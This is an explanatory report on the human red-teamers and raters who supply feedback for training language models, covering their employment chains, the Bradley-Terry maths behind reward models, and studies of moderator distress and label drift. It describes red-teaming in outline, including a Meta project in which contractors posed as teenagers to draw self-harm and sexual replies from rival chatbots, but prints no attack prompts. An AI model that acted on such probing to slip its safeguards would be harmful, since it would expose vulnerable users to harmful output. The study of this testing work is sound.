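# Protecting Red-Teamers and Feedback Raters Whose Inputs Expose Their Own Judgments

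## Who supplies these judgments, and what do they reveal?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from huge quantities of text and then from people who tell the developer which answers are better, which are harmful, and how to get past the model's safeguards. A rater (also called an "annotator" or "data labeler" in job advertisements) is paid to compare, score or label model outputs or other content. A red-teamer deliberately tries to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can fix the fault. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to war games in which some members of the US armed forces played the enemy, which was red during the Cold War. Both jobs resemble the older job of content moderator, who reviews users' posts on a platform and decides whether they stay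 up. A developer's oversight signal is whatever it learns about good and bad behaviour from human labels, comparisons and attack reports.

Each input takes only a click or a sentence, but it records how someone judged or what they were able to think up. A rater reads a chatbot's joke about immigrants and marks it "hateful". A red-teamer, writing as a girl with an eating disorder, asks a chatbot how to hide her binges from her parents, and notes whether it helps. Another rater compares two answers to a man who wonders whether to give up his job to nurse his father, and chooses the one that stresses duty to the family over the one that tells him to protect his own life.

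### From developer to worker

Some companies use their own employees for this work. Gillespie and colleagues write that employees who red-team usually have secure jobs and know the technology, but they may be unable to refuse the task, or to raise concerns in public without breaching a non-disclosure agreement. Companies can also assign labelling to staff who never applied for it. Meta drafted engineers in its 6,500-person Applied AI unit to label data, and Stan (2026) reports in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that the unit was in open revolt by June 2026.

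Developers also invite outsiders to test their models. OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, most of them from cybersecurity or trust and safety, the departments that deal with abuse on platforms. Gillespie and colleagues note that experts in such partnerships tend to receive credits, job openings or prestige instead of money. Outside evaluators have a more formal role at Anthropic. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, they contribute to the decision to launch, although Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. In the summer of 2023, over 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a hacking conference, attacked the largest models of the day.

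Much of the routine work goes through intermediaries. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the research organisation SOMO, lists at least 30 that work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia, including 18 for Amazon. The count is based on public sources and is probably too low, since Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which annotation services they used. Some intermediaries are outsourcing firms, such as Telus Digital and Sama, which typically employ or contract people to provide a service to a client. Others are crowdwork platforms, such as Scale AI and Mercor, which offer tasks to a large pool of remote freelancers. These freelancers are often paid by the task, and only if the client accepts the result.

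Several companies can stand between an AI developer and the workers who supply these judgments. Google buys data work from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some of the workers itself and gets others from at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. A person who rates Google's chatbot may therefore deal only with a staffing firm that Google did not hire. Agencies that supply OpenAI manage more than 10,000 contractors, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). Anthropic engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and writes its standards for their wellness into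 its procurement contracts, which are agreements between companies that the workers do not sign.

Job titles don't reliably show who does what. A former annotator on Meta's models, contracted through the outsourcing firm Covalen, told the Irish Examiner (*AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*) that the job was to write both the prompts and the responses. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or red-teamed, and 25 of them did more than one. Only nine did any red-teaming, while 51 moderated content. A result about "content workers" in general is therefore mostly about moderators, and may not carry over to the people who attack and rate AI models.

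### How a comparison trains a model

The developer uses a harm label directly in training, adjusting a classifier until it gives the text the same label. A comparison needs one more step, because "A is better than B" doesn't give either answer a score.

Developers get the number from a reward model, a model that they train on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and then use to train another model. The usual assumption is that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that the further apart two scores are, the more reliably people pick the higher one. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave this assumption its standard form in 1952:

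P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the scores as the logarithm of the odds, rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 60 of 100 raters prefer the answer about duty, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90–10 split gives about 2.197. Only the gap has meaning, because adding ten points to both scores changes no prediction.

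In practice, a hundred people rarely vote on the same pair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares its own dataset with two older open ones, and in both of those a single person judged each prompt. The reward model has to pool such single votes across similar questions. After each comparison, the training procedure adjusts the scores slightly to make the rater's choice more probable, and after many thousands of comparisons the model can score answers that nobody has rated. The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A method called direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, but the raters' mistakes still reach the chatbot.

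The formula doesn't depend on who the raters are, so a developer could fit it to anonymous votes. Anthropic's HH, one of the older datasets, has no breakdown by rater. It holds 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Companies still need attribution, the linking of a particular label, prompt or judgment to the person who gave it, so that they can pay people, check quality and study why raters disagree.

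### What a reader can infer about the author

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, estimated people's values from their choices between chatbot answers. They showed 15,000 people in five countries 20 everyday prompts each, about travel or writing help for example. For most prompts, the researchers had prepared an answer at each end of a scale of values, such as secular to traditional, and one in the middle. They coded each choice as 1, 0.5 or 0 and averaged each person's codes. This placed people on two scales that, the researchers point out, also track common political divides, though nobody had to answer a question about politics or religion. The study was meant to map populations, and an average over at most 20 answers is a rough guide to any one person. But raters answer far more than 20 questions. In Community Alignment, a dataset the same team collected from 3,603 raters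 through a labelling platform, the median rater made 67 comparisons, and 44 per cent of the comparisons include a written explanation of the choice.

How much a comparison reveals about a rater depends on the answers offered. The paper's example is a user who is struggling with a loss. If one reply mentions the support of faith and the other says that healing takes time, the choice reflects something about the rater's religion. If both replies are secular, the choice reveals almost nothing about it, and the model learns almost nothing about what religious users want. Ordinary sampling mostly produces sets without this kind of contrast. In 60 to 80 per cent of sets of four answers, the models tested offered no answer at the traditional end, or none that put economic and physical security ahead of personal autonomy. The remedy is to ask one model for four answers that represent diverse values,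 which makes the data much better for training. It must also make each choice more revealing, because the model learns from the same differences between answers that expose the rater's values.

Harm labels are less clear evidence of a rater's views. A rater who marks the joke about immigrants as hateful may hold that view or may be applying the vendor's guidelines, and an outsider who sees only the label cannot tell which. Sometimes a label suggests more about the rater's experience than their opinions. A rater who recognises a coded slur, or the particular way people with anorexia talk about food, may have learned to do so through painful personal experience. Developers have reason to want such people. Gillespie and colleagues cite the ethicist Rumman Chowdhury's argument that red-teaming on race, gender or class needs testers of diverse backgrounds, and they add that asking marginalised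 people to elaborate on their own marginalisation easily becomes exploitative.

Red-teamers play a part when they write attack prompts. They may have to take on the persona of a harasser, a trafficker or a terrorist, write what that person would try, and then judge how harmful the output is. The prompt is good evidence of their skill at imagining harm, and perhaps of their knowledge about the groups they had to research, but poor evidence of what they believe. Gillespie and colleagues quote one red-teamer as saying, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." When testers judge the output, however, they drop the part and are supposed to be sincere. In an early Anthropic project, several hundred crowdworkers both provoked the chatbot and rated its replies, so a single record could hold a pretended wish and a real opinion.

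In a Meta project known internally as Cannes, hundreds of contractors managed by Covalen posed as under-18s, sent prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, and logged the replies in spreadsheets, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. WIRED, which broke the story, saw one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds concerned suicide and self-harm, hundreds more concerned eating disorders, and at least 239 concerned sex or romantic relationships, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta内部项目曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. Meta called the work responsible, industry-standard testing, and that may well be right. But someone who came across one row of the spreadsheet, with a contractor's name beside it and no mention of the project, would find it hard to tell that the contractor was pretending.

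### Who may be reading

The employer or vendor is closest to the worker. It pays the worker, so it can usually match a name to the account, and it decides who gets more tasks. The client, meaning the developer, may receive only labels with a worker number attached, but it holds most of the power. Silva found single clients that accounted for between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, and a vendor that dependent on one client would find it hard to refuse if the client asked who wrote something. Clients and vendors are also not always independent of each other. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, Google cut its ties with the platform, reportedly to keep its data and plans out of Meta's reach.

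The public sees inputs when a developer publishes a dataset, as Meta did with Community Alignment, or when a file leaks. Workers also describe the job themselves, including 19 who report on their own workplaces in the Data Workers' Inquiry, an international research project. Many of them use their own names, but most of the workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's study stayed anonymous because of the risk of retaliation.

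Police, prosecutors, courts and regulators might take an interest in a message about sex written in a child's voice, though they are unlikely to care about a vote on how to comfort a mourner. The three companies that the Cannes testers targeted didn't know about the project and had no contract with the testers, so they had no reason to read the messages as a test.

Whether an input can harm the person who gave it depends on who sees it. A vendor won't judge a red-teamer for a vile prompt it ordered, but a stranger who finds the prompt may. By contrast, a vote for a religious answer doesn't interest the police, but a rater who suspects that the client wants secular answers may hesitate to cast it.

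### When a cost to the person becomes an error in the data

That hesitation connects the worker's interest to the developer's, because harm to the worker can lead to errors in the data. But a rater can also lose sleep over the material and still label every item correctly. If the pressure does change what people report, the kind of change matters as much as the amount.

In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 raters prefer the answer about duty. If exhaustion makes everyone click the wrong answer one time in five, 12 votes move away from duty and 8 move towards it. The split becomes 56 to 44 and the gap in reward shrinks from 0.405 to 0.241, so the model learns the right preference too weakly. Now suppose nobody is tired, but 20 of the 60 click the other answer because a vote for duty might make them look old-fashioned to the client. There are still 20 wrong votes, but the split is 40 to 60,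 the gap is −0.405, and the model learns the opposite of what most raters think. If those 20 people skip the question instead, the remaining votes divide evenly at 40 each and the preference disappears, even though every vote is sincere.

Red-teaming data has no such split to recalculate. A tester who thinks of an ugly attack but decides not to put it on record leaves nothing in the data, and the developer may take the missing report as a sign that the model is safe.

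## How does the work harm the people who do it?

Most measurements of harm come from moderators, who look at terrible material but don't produce it. These measurements are a reasonable guide for raters who label abuse, though those raters may see fewer images. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 82 per cent of people who moderated handled images, compared with 56 per cent of those who labelled data. The measurements are a weaker guide for red-teamers, who do produce such material, and they don't apply to raters who compare harmless answers, such as two answers about a holiday.

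### What reviewing does to moderators

Someone with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) relives a terrible event in unwanted memories or nightmares, avoids reminders of it, and stays on edge. Seeing such an event on a screen does not normally count towards the diagnosis. Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has made an exception for people who repeatedly see such material for work, so a moderator who reviews videos of child abuse can qualify.

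Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, studied two groups of moderators. The larger group was 166 people, mostly young men, whom the researchers reached through international contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. These moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds had moderated content involving the physical or sexual abuse of children. In the two weeks before the survey, they had an average of 13 unwanted memories of things they had seen at work.

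On a standard PTSD questionnaire, 25.9 per cent of these moderators scored above the cut-off for a "probable" diagnosis. The figure for depression was 48.5 per cent. More than two-thirds had at least moderate physical complaints, such as headaches or stomach trouble, and 18.3 per cent drank at a hazardous level. But the average PTSD score was about 14, roughly half the cut-off. Most of the moderators were not ill, but a large minority had many symptoms.

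A probable diagnosis is only a questionnaire score that usually accompanies an actual diagnosis. In the second group, 45 people in the Seattle area, trained clinicians also interviewed everybody, so the researchers could check the scores. Nineteen of the 45 were moderators, and the other 26 labelled data or gave technical support, in jobs that weren't supposed to involve anything distressing. On the questionnaires, five of the 19 moderators (26.3 per cent) passed the cut-off for PTSD and eight (42.1 per cent) passed the one for depression, much as in the international group. But in the interviews, the clinicians found that only one of the 19 currently had PTSD.

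So the figure of about 26 per cent is best read as the share of moderators who should see a clinician. Gauthier and colleagues compare it with the general population, in which between 0.2 and 8.4 per cent of people have PTSD in a given year. That comparison overstates the effect of the job, because 15.4 per cent of the data labellers and support workers who took the same questionnaires also passed the cut-off for PTSD, and 30.8 per cent passed the one for depression. Neither score differed reliably between these workers and the moderators.

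The groups did differ in the interviews, which produced the paper's most striking statistics. The first is an effect size of d = 1.50 for the severity of PTSD symptoms. d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and by convention 0.8 is large. The moderators averaged 5.61 and the comparison group 0.04, on a scale that runs to 80. A difference of less than six points produces such a large d because almost everyone in the comparison group scored zero, which makes the spread small too. The moderators clearly had more symptoms than the comparison group, but their symptoms were mild on average.

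The second statistic, a relative risk of 8.22 for a current mood disorder such as depression, is weak evidence because it depends on only three people. Relative risk is the share of people affected in one group divided by the share in the other. Three of the 19 moderators had a mood disorder (15.8 per cent) and none of the 26 others did. Dividing by zero gives no value, so the 8.22 must come from some adjustment for the zero. If one support worker had also had a mood disorder, the ratio would have been about 4.1. If the job made no difference and three of the 45 people happened to have a mood disorder, all three would be moderators about 7 per cent of the time.

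The figures for past depression are more reliable: 11 of 19 moderators had been depressed, compared with 7 of 26 people in the comparison group, a relative risk of 2.15. But nobody had assessed these people before they took the job, so some of the depression may have come first. When the clinicians repeated the interviews three months later, the moderators still had more PTSD symptoms, but the groups no longer differed in mood disorders. Ten of the 26 people in the comparison group drank at a hazardous level, compared with two of the 19 moderators, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that customer support can also be distressing. If so, the moderators would look less healthy when compared with people in an easier job.

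This study defined data labellers in a way that excluded anyone who expected to encounter distressing content. That definition leaves out the raters who teach a model to recognise hate speech or child abuse, so the study does not show that data labelling is safe.

### Exposure or working conditions?

In both of Gauthier and colleagues' groups, the number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing content had no reliable connection with PTSD or depression. The strongest connection was with a habit of negative thoughts about oneself, followed by stress in daily life and by avoidant coping, which means dealing with a problem by denying it, giving up or drinking. Moderators who thought their company cared little about wellness were more depressed, but did not reliably have more PTSD symptoms. In the international group, moderators who had talked about their job with fewer people also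 had more symptoms of both PTSD and depression, which gives some reason to worry about contracts that forbid such talk.

The paper's abstract concludes that these findings "strongly implicate organizational context", but the evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. Moderators rated their company's culture and their own mood in the same sitting, and a depressed person may well view an employer more negatively. Workplace culture was not among the predictors the researchers found for symptoms three months later. Negative thoughts and avoidant coping were, but the questionnaire on negative thoughts includes statements such as "I'm a loser", which is close to asking about depression twice.

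*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about exposure. It surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company in the entertainment industry. The researchers measured distress with ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4, and found that 24.4 per cent of the moderators were moderately to severely distressed. About a third had scores that suggest clinical depression. After adjustment for sex, region and time in the job, moderators who encountered distressing content every day scored 4.49 points higher for distress than those who encountered it weekly or monthly, and 4.68 points higher than those who encountered it less often. Symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from witnessing other people's suffering, followed the same pattern.

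This pattern looks more like a threshold than the dose–response effect Spence and DeMarco call it. Moderators who saw distressing material every week were hardly worse off than those who saw it a few times a year, and only those who saw it daily did noticeably worse. The question also asked about content that the moderators found distressing. Someone who is already struggling will probably find more of the content distressing and so report more exposure.

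The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because exposure varied more in one group of moderators than in the other. At the entertainment company, 29 per cent of the moderators saw distressing content daily and 44 per cent saw it less than once a month or never, so exposure varied enough for an effect to show. Gauthier and colleagues' moderators typically spent between two and four hours a day on such content, perhaps because employers impose limits. When exposure is that similar, it can't explain much of why some moderators fall ill and others don't. The researchers acknowledge this and add that a stronger connection might well appear with longer hours. Their result therefore doesn't justify raising the daily limit.

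Both papers are mainly cross-sectional, meaning they compare different people at one moment instead of following the same people from before the job until after it. Such a survey can show how common distress is and what correlates with it. Even with more participants, it can't show that the job caused the distress, because troubled people may be more likely to take the job or less able to find another one. It can also miss harm, since the moderators who suffered most may have resigned before the survey.

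The results also depend on who answers. In 2024 Spence and colleagues published an earlier survey, circulated anonymously online, in which 34.6 per cent of moderators were moderately to severely distressed. Nobody knows how many people saw the link and ignored it, and moderators whom the job had traumatised may have had more reason to respond. This is much less of a problem in the company survey, which had a response rate of 80 per cent, and its figure was ten points lower. The gap could be because the open survey attracted the unhappiest moderators, but the company's moderators were also younger and had spent an average of 21 months in the role, compared with 52 in the open survey. Some moderators surveyed through their employer may also say they are fine when they are not, even if the survey is anonymous. The company also approved the final manuscript.

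### The moderators who left

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is useful because it includes moderators who have left the job, whom surveys of current workers miss. The study surveyed 134 people who had moderated for Meta, TikTok or another platform from outsourcing hubs in Africa, and interviewed 15 of them. Of the 134, 83 had already left. On the same ten questions that Spence and DeMarco used, 55 per cent scored as severely or moderately-to-severely distressed. The average score was 21.9, about double the 10.69 at the entertainment company.

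Abdelkadir and colleagues attribute the gap to conditions in Africa, where moderators have weaker legal protection and worse employers. That would not surprise me, but the comparison can't establish it.

Two-thirds of the African moderators had seen distressing content several times a day, whereas fewer than a third of the company's moderators saw it even once a day. Most of the African moderators had left the job, while everyone in the company's sample still did it. The 44 who still worked for TikTok averaged 17.2, so comparing only current moderators removes about two-fifths of the gap, and the difference in exposure could explain much of the rest. The researchers also recruited through moderators' online groups, including union groups, and people with a grievance are more likely to belong to a union.

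The comparison within Africa is more informative. Former TikTok moderators averaged 21.1, nearly four points more than current ones. When Abdelkadir and colleagues controlled for several factors, current moderators still scored 3.7 points lower than former ones, and former moderators who had found another job scored 4.1 points lower than those who had not. Each step up a seven-level scale of exposure frequency, from rarely to several times a day, went with 0.9 points more distress, or about 5.4 points across the whole scale. By this reckoning, exposure and unemployment do a similar amount of harm.

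The paper describes the harm to former moderators as permanent, which a single survey can't show. Former moderators may be distressed because the worst-affected people left first, or because losing a salary made them miserable. Their distress had no reliable relationship to the number of months since they had stopped, so these data show no sign that they recover or steadily get worse with time.

Moderators described their working conditions in the interviews. Several had answered advertisements for customer service or translation and learned only in training what the job was. Many had moved to another country for it on short work permits, which then expired without the employer completing the paperwork. One of them said, "When I see a police officer, my heart will fail." Another had a target of about 20 reported videos an hour. When the queue was empty, he had to keep refreshing the screen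 so that the software would record him as busy.

Other accounts link the harm directly to the content. A man who had moderated for Meta was afraid of blood and road accidents, and kept away from his partner and small daughter during flashbacks. A South African woman who had reviewed videos of rape and murder gave up her evening walks and no longer trusted taxi drivers. The effects of the videos are hard to separate from those of the employer, because the employer sets the quota that determines how many videos a person sees, and an expired permit makes it difficult to leave.

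Some of the same workforce has trained AI models. Sama, the outsourcing firm that moderated Facebook from Kenya, also had Kenyan workers label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI, so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid them. Those workers read text instead of watching videos.

### What producing harm may add

Red-teamers also read disturbing material, but they prompt the model to produce it, which could cause a different kind of injury. In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues proposed the term moral injury for lasting guilt or shame that comes from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's own moral beliefs. A moderator might suffer it after watching abuse that nobody stopped, and a red-teamer might suffer it after writing in the role of an abuser. None of the three moderator surveys measured moral injury.

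In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues asked a small number of red-teamers about their experience. Their survey included nine red-teamers, four of whom did only red-teaming. Of the 22 people they interviewed, seven red-teamed, and one of those did only that. One interviewee described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language, then bringing what they learned back to the team. From such accounts, the researchers conclude that the better workers were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce harmful output.

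If that is right, the job is unpleasant in a way most jobs aren't, since doing well is usually some comfort on a bad day. But Zhang and colleagues don't say how many people felt this way, and they didn't measure how good anyone was at the work, so the finding is only an observation from interviews. They then presented 11 problems of content work to 14 workers in two workshops, and the participants found moral injury among the three least accurate. This is weak evidence against it, since half of the 14 were moderators or analysts and only one described themselves as an AI tester.

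The red-teamers in the study reacted differently to the work. One was content to take a walk or play Tetris after an upsetting image, but thought that anybody who did the work for six and a half hours a day might need to be forced to take such breaks. Another didn't feel affected enough to use the support on offer. Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with harmful content, and an hour and a half at a stretch. Most people in the whole survey spent 30 to 40 hours a week on it, and those with longer hours tended to sleep worse. Red-teaming might therefore look less harmful than it is because the red-teamers spent fewer hours on it.

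One interviewee's remark comes closest to isolating what is special about the job, which is having to think up harmful prompts. This person sometimes tested models with a ready-made list of such prompts and found it reassuring to be able to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this," even though the harmful answers would have been much the same either way.

### The argument from "interactional labor"

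Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) generalize this idea in *When Testing AI Tests Us*. They start from a red-teamer's daily work, which is to play a malicious person, imagine the harm that person could do, get the model to do it, record the result, and begin again. They call this "interactional labor" to distinguish it from the work of moderators, who review existing content.

Pendse and colleagues point to people who take an active part in real harm. American veterans who killed someone in war have more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers control for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety. Pendse and colleagues attribute this to how such acts affect people's view of themselves. Someone who has done a terrible thing may feel guilt or shame at being the kind of person who could do it, which is the mechanism behind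 moral injury.

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can distress people even when they know they are harming nobody. They cite a virtual reality experiment as evidence that people can become distressed when they hurt a character they know to be artificial, and they add that red-teamers have reported guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. They conclude that if the work can injure people, employers owe red-teamers protection, just as a laboratory owes its staff protective clothing.

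The last piece of evidence is less independent than it looks. The paper relies mainly on two sources for red-teamers' symptoms, the interviews by Zhang and colleagues and a newspaper essay by two people who had done the work, and Jina Suh is an author of both academic papers. The paper also gives 93.1 per cent as the share of moderators in a survey by Spence and colleagues who were moderately to severely distressed. Spence and DeMarco give 34.6 per cent for what appears to be the same survey. This doesn't refute the argument, but it means the argument has to depend mainly on the analogies.

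*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) recreated a notorious 1960s study in virtual reality. Milgram had told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test, and in one version 65 per cent went all the way to 450 volts. The stranger was an accomplice and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. In the virtual version, the stranger was a computer-generated woman, and all 34 participants knew it.

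People can feel bad about hurting someone who does not exist. In one experiment, 23 of the participants could see and hear the virtual woman to whom they gave electric shocks. She showed more and more discomfort, protested that she had never agreed to this, and finally slumped forward. Six of the 23 stopped before the last shock, and 12 said they had wanted to stop at some point. Their heart rates rose from about 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 by the end. A few tried to help her by stressing the right answer as they read out the options.

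But most red-teaming of chatbots takes place in text, so the other 11 participants are the better match for it. They saw the woman only during a short introduction, and then read her answers as text. All 11 gave every shock, and only one had wanted to stop. Their hearts sped up at the beginning, from about 78 to 82 beats a minute, but were back at 79 by the end. Pendse and colleagues are right that this group showed some signs of stress, and that these signs were weaker. However, the woman never protested in the text version, so the experiment is not a clean comparison of text with pictures. A chatbot that answers a red-teamer in the voice of a frightened child may have a stronger effect than a few silent answers on a memory test.

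The experiment is even weaker evidence of lasting harm. The shocks took about ten minutes, and the researchers designed the session so that any distress would pass. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* quotes a critic who thought the experience "capable of traumatizing its subject despite its virtual nature". The critic was objecting on ethical grounds to running the study, and no participant is known to have suffered trauma.

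The analogy with soldiers is weaker still. A soldier who has killed cannot undo it, may have been in mortal danger at the time, and may know the face of the person who died. A slaughterhouse worker kills real animals for hours, usually to pay the rent. A red-teamer has no victim, only the knowledge of having thought of something cruel, which may be enough to make some people ashamed. But moral injury by definition requires an act that violates the person's own beliefs, and a red-teamer may believe that writing a groomer's message so that a model learns to refuse it is a good deed. Whether the job injures that person depends on whether they still believe this after writing a hundred such messages.

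Actors are a closer comparison, which Pendse and colleagues also make. An actor harms nobody either, and everyone involved knows it is a performance. Even so, some actors who played depressed or dying patients for medical students began to notice similar symptoms in themselves, and others had nightmares about things that happened only to their characters. These are case reports, so they show that a role can affect a person after the performance, but not how often it does. For red-teamers, the most direct test would be to randomly assign them either to write their own attacks or to run somebody else's, and to compare how they felt some weeks later. If inventing the attacks is itself harmful, the first group should be worse off even though both groups had read equally nasty replies.

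### Why some surveys found little distress

The first large surveys of people who did this kind of work for AI developers produced much more positive results than the interviews. One came from Anthropic's early project with crowdworkers in 2022. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that the red-teamers in that project felt positively about the task. Anthropic also hired reviewers to read and rate transcripts of the attacks. After ten tasks, each reviewer could take a survey about how often they felt various emotions. They reported low levels of negative feelings and higher levels of positive ones, and some told the company that the work was fun.

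There is no reason to disbelieve them. Trying to outwit a machine can be enjoyable, and the crowdworkers had considerable freedom to choose what to attack. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. Attacks involving insults, discrimination or dishonesty were common, while those involving child abuse were rare. People who disliked the job could also stop. About 15 per cent of the red-teamers made about 80 per cent of the attacks, and those who kept coming back were probably not the ones it upset.

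When DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, surveyed its raters in 2021, 62.3 per cent said the work had a worse effect on them than similar tasks. In 2022, 13 out of 209 said so, or about 6 per cent. Differences in the material, the task and the wording of the question are more likely to explain the drop than a change in the raters' resilience.

The wording of the questions alone could explain much of the difference in survey results. When a survey asks whether a task was worse than similar ones, the answer depends on the rater's usual work. Someone who normally draws boxes around cars in photographs may truthfully say that a page of insults was worse without being distressed by it, while someone who normally labels videos of beheadings may be very distressed and still say that the same page was no worse. Anthropic's question about how often people felt certain emotions doesn't ask for a comparison,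 but the answers can't show whether the task caused those emotions. Neither question resembles the ones that Spence and DeMarco asked moderators, so comparing the percentages can't show that moderators suffer more than raters.

The amount of work also differs. A crowdworker who does ten tasks and fills in a form spends only an afternoon on it, while more than three-quarters of the people in Zhang and colleagues' survey were full-time employees, and most of them spent nearly the whole working week with harmful material. Zhang and colleagues also asked directly about the work's negative effects, which makes people more likely to think of some.

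The surveys from 2021 and 2022 concerned an earlier generation of models and are poor evidence about contractors who spend their days posing as suicidal teenagers, as in Meta's Cannes project. Pendse and colleagues expect the human share of the work to become nastier as developers automate the easier attacks and leave people with the ones software can't generate. They also expect voice models to cause problems. Moderators often mute a video to make it bearable, but someone testing a voice has to listen to it.

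## Does distress change the labels?

The rates of PTSD and depression that Gauthier and colleagues found don't show how good the moderators' decisions were.

Distress could change the labels in four ways. Someone who sees abuse every day may become desensitized and stop counting milder cases as harmful. Someone the work has put on edge may become hypervigilant and see threats in innocent remarks. A tired person may click without really reading. And if the most upset people leave, the labels will come to reflect the judgment of those who stay, even if nobody has changed their mind.

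A developer can tell these apart by mixing in test posts whose correct labels it has already settled. Suppose a new rater gets 100 harmful and 100 harmless test posts, and marks 80 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones as harmful. The table shows how these invented figures would change. The threshold rows show the effect of moving the rater's threshold by 0.3 standard deviations, assuming that perceived harm follows a bell curve within each set of posts.

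| State of the rater | Harmful posts marked harmful | Harmless posts marked harmful |
|---|---|---|
| New to the job | 80 | 20 |
| Desensitized (higher threshold) | 71 | 13 |
| Hypervigilant (lower threshold) | 87 | 29 |
| Tired, a fifth of clicks random | 74 | 26 |
| Tired, a fifth of clicks automatically "harmless" | 64 | 16 |

Automatic clicking on "harmless" is easy to confuse with desensitization because both lead a rater to mark fewer posts as harmful, whether or not the posts are. But automatic clicking removes a fifth of both the correct marks and the false alarms, while desensitization, which raises the rater's threshold, removes about a third of the false alarms and only a ninth of the correct marks. The table leaves out departures because they change the group's average but not any individual rater's figures.

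Asking more people averages out random clicks, but it doesn't correct a drift that all raters share. Comparisons are less vulnerable to such a drift because the reward model learns only from the gap between the two answers' scores. If both answers seem less offensive than they used to, by the same amount, the gap stays the same. But if only one answer is offensive, it loses part of its penalty.

### Getting used to hate

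*Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two representative surveys in Poland, of 1,007 and 682 people, and one experiment. In the first survey, adults who often came across hate speech found hateful statements less offensive and were more prejudiced against the groups targeted. Exposure may not have caused these differences, because prejudiced people may have friends who post more hate speech.

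The experiment is better evidence of cause. About 76 students read five pages from discussion forums, supposedly to assess the design. For half of them, one of the five comments on each page was hate speech against a minority. Everyone then rated 15 insulting statements about various groups from 1 to 7 for offensiveness, according to Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance*. The students who had read the hateful comments rated the statements significantly less offensive and scored higher for prejudice.

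With about 38 students in each half, a difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison only if d is at least 0.46, or nearly half a standard deviation. That is a large effect for five comments to have, and small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate the true effect.

Langenkamp's University of Oslo thesis, *When Hatred Becomes Mundane*, used a different design, in which American crowdworkers read half of a set of offensive statements and then rated the whole set. They didn't rate the familiar statements as less offensive than the new ones. They did rate statements late in the session as less offensive than early ones. This is closer to what would happen in a rater's working day, but boredom could also explain it.

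Research on other kinds of wrongdoing gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron sent news headlines about corporate misdeeds, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, to the phones of 607 Americans for 15 days. On the sixteenth day, participants rated how unethical 16 misdeeds were, half of them new, on a scale from 0 to 100. The misdeeds they had seen before averaged 79.40 and the new ones 80.85, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. Ratings fell by roughly another half a point each time the number of views doubled. Participants were also less angry about the familiar misdeeds, which seems to explain most of the drop.

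A shift of a point or two would change a yes-or-no label only on posts that were already near the cutoff. Raters, however, may see thousands of posts, far more than any of these experiments included, though they rarely see the same post repeatedly. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to hold for different descriptions of the same misdeed, but they haven't tested this, and posts about separate incidents differ even more from what the experiments tested.

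People may get used to some kinds of material more easily than others. Rinat Meerson and colleagues surveyed Austrians twice in 2023 and found that the more often people encountered vulgar or harsh language online, the less they supported moderating it, as Barr reports for the University of Vienna. Their support for action against threats and discrimination did not weaken with exposure. If raters respond the same way, their labels for rudeness would drift first. The effect may also depend on the person. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *When reclaiming derogatory language goes wrong*, conservatives who had heard gay people use reclaimed slurs found later hate speech less offensive, while liberals showed no significant change.

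### Does the job itself protect people?

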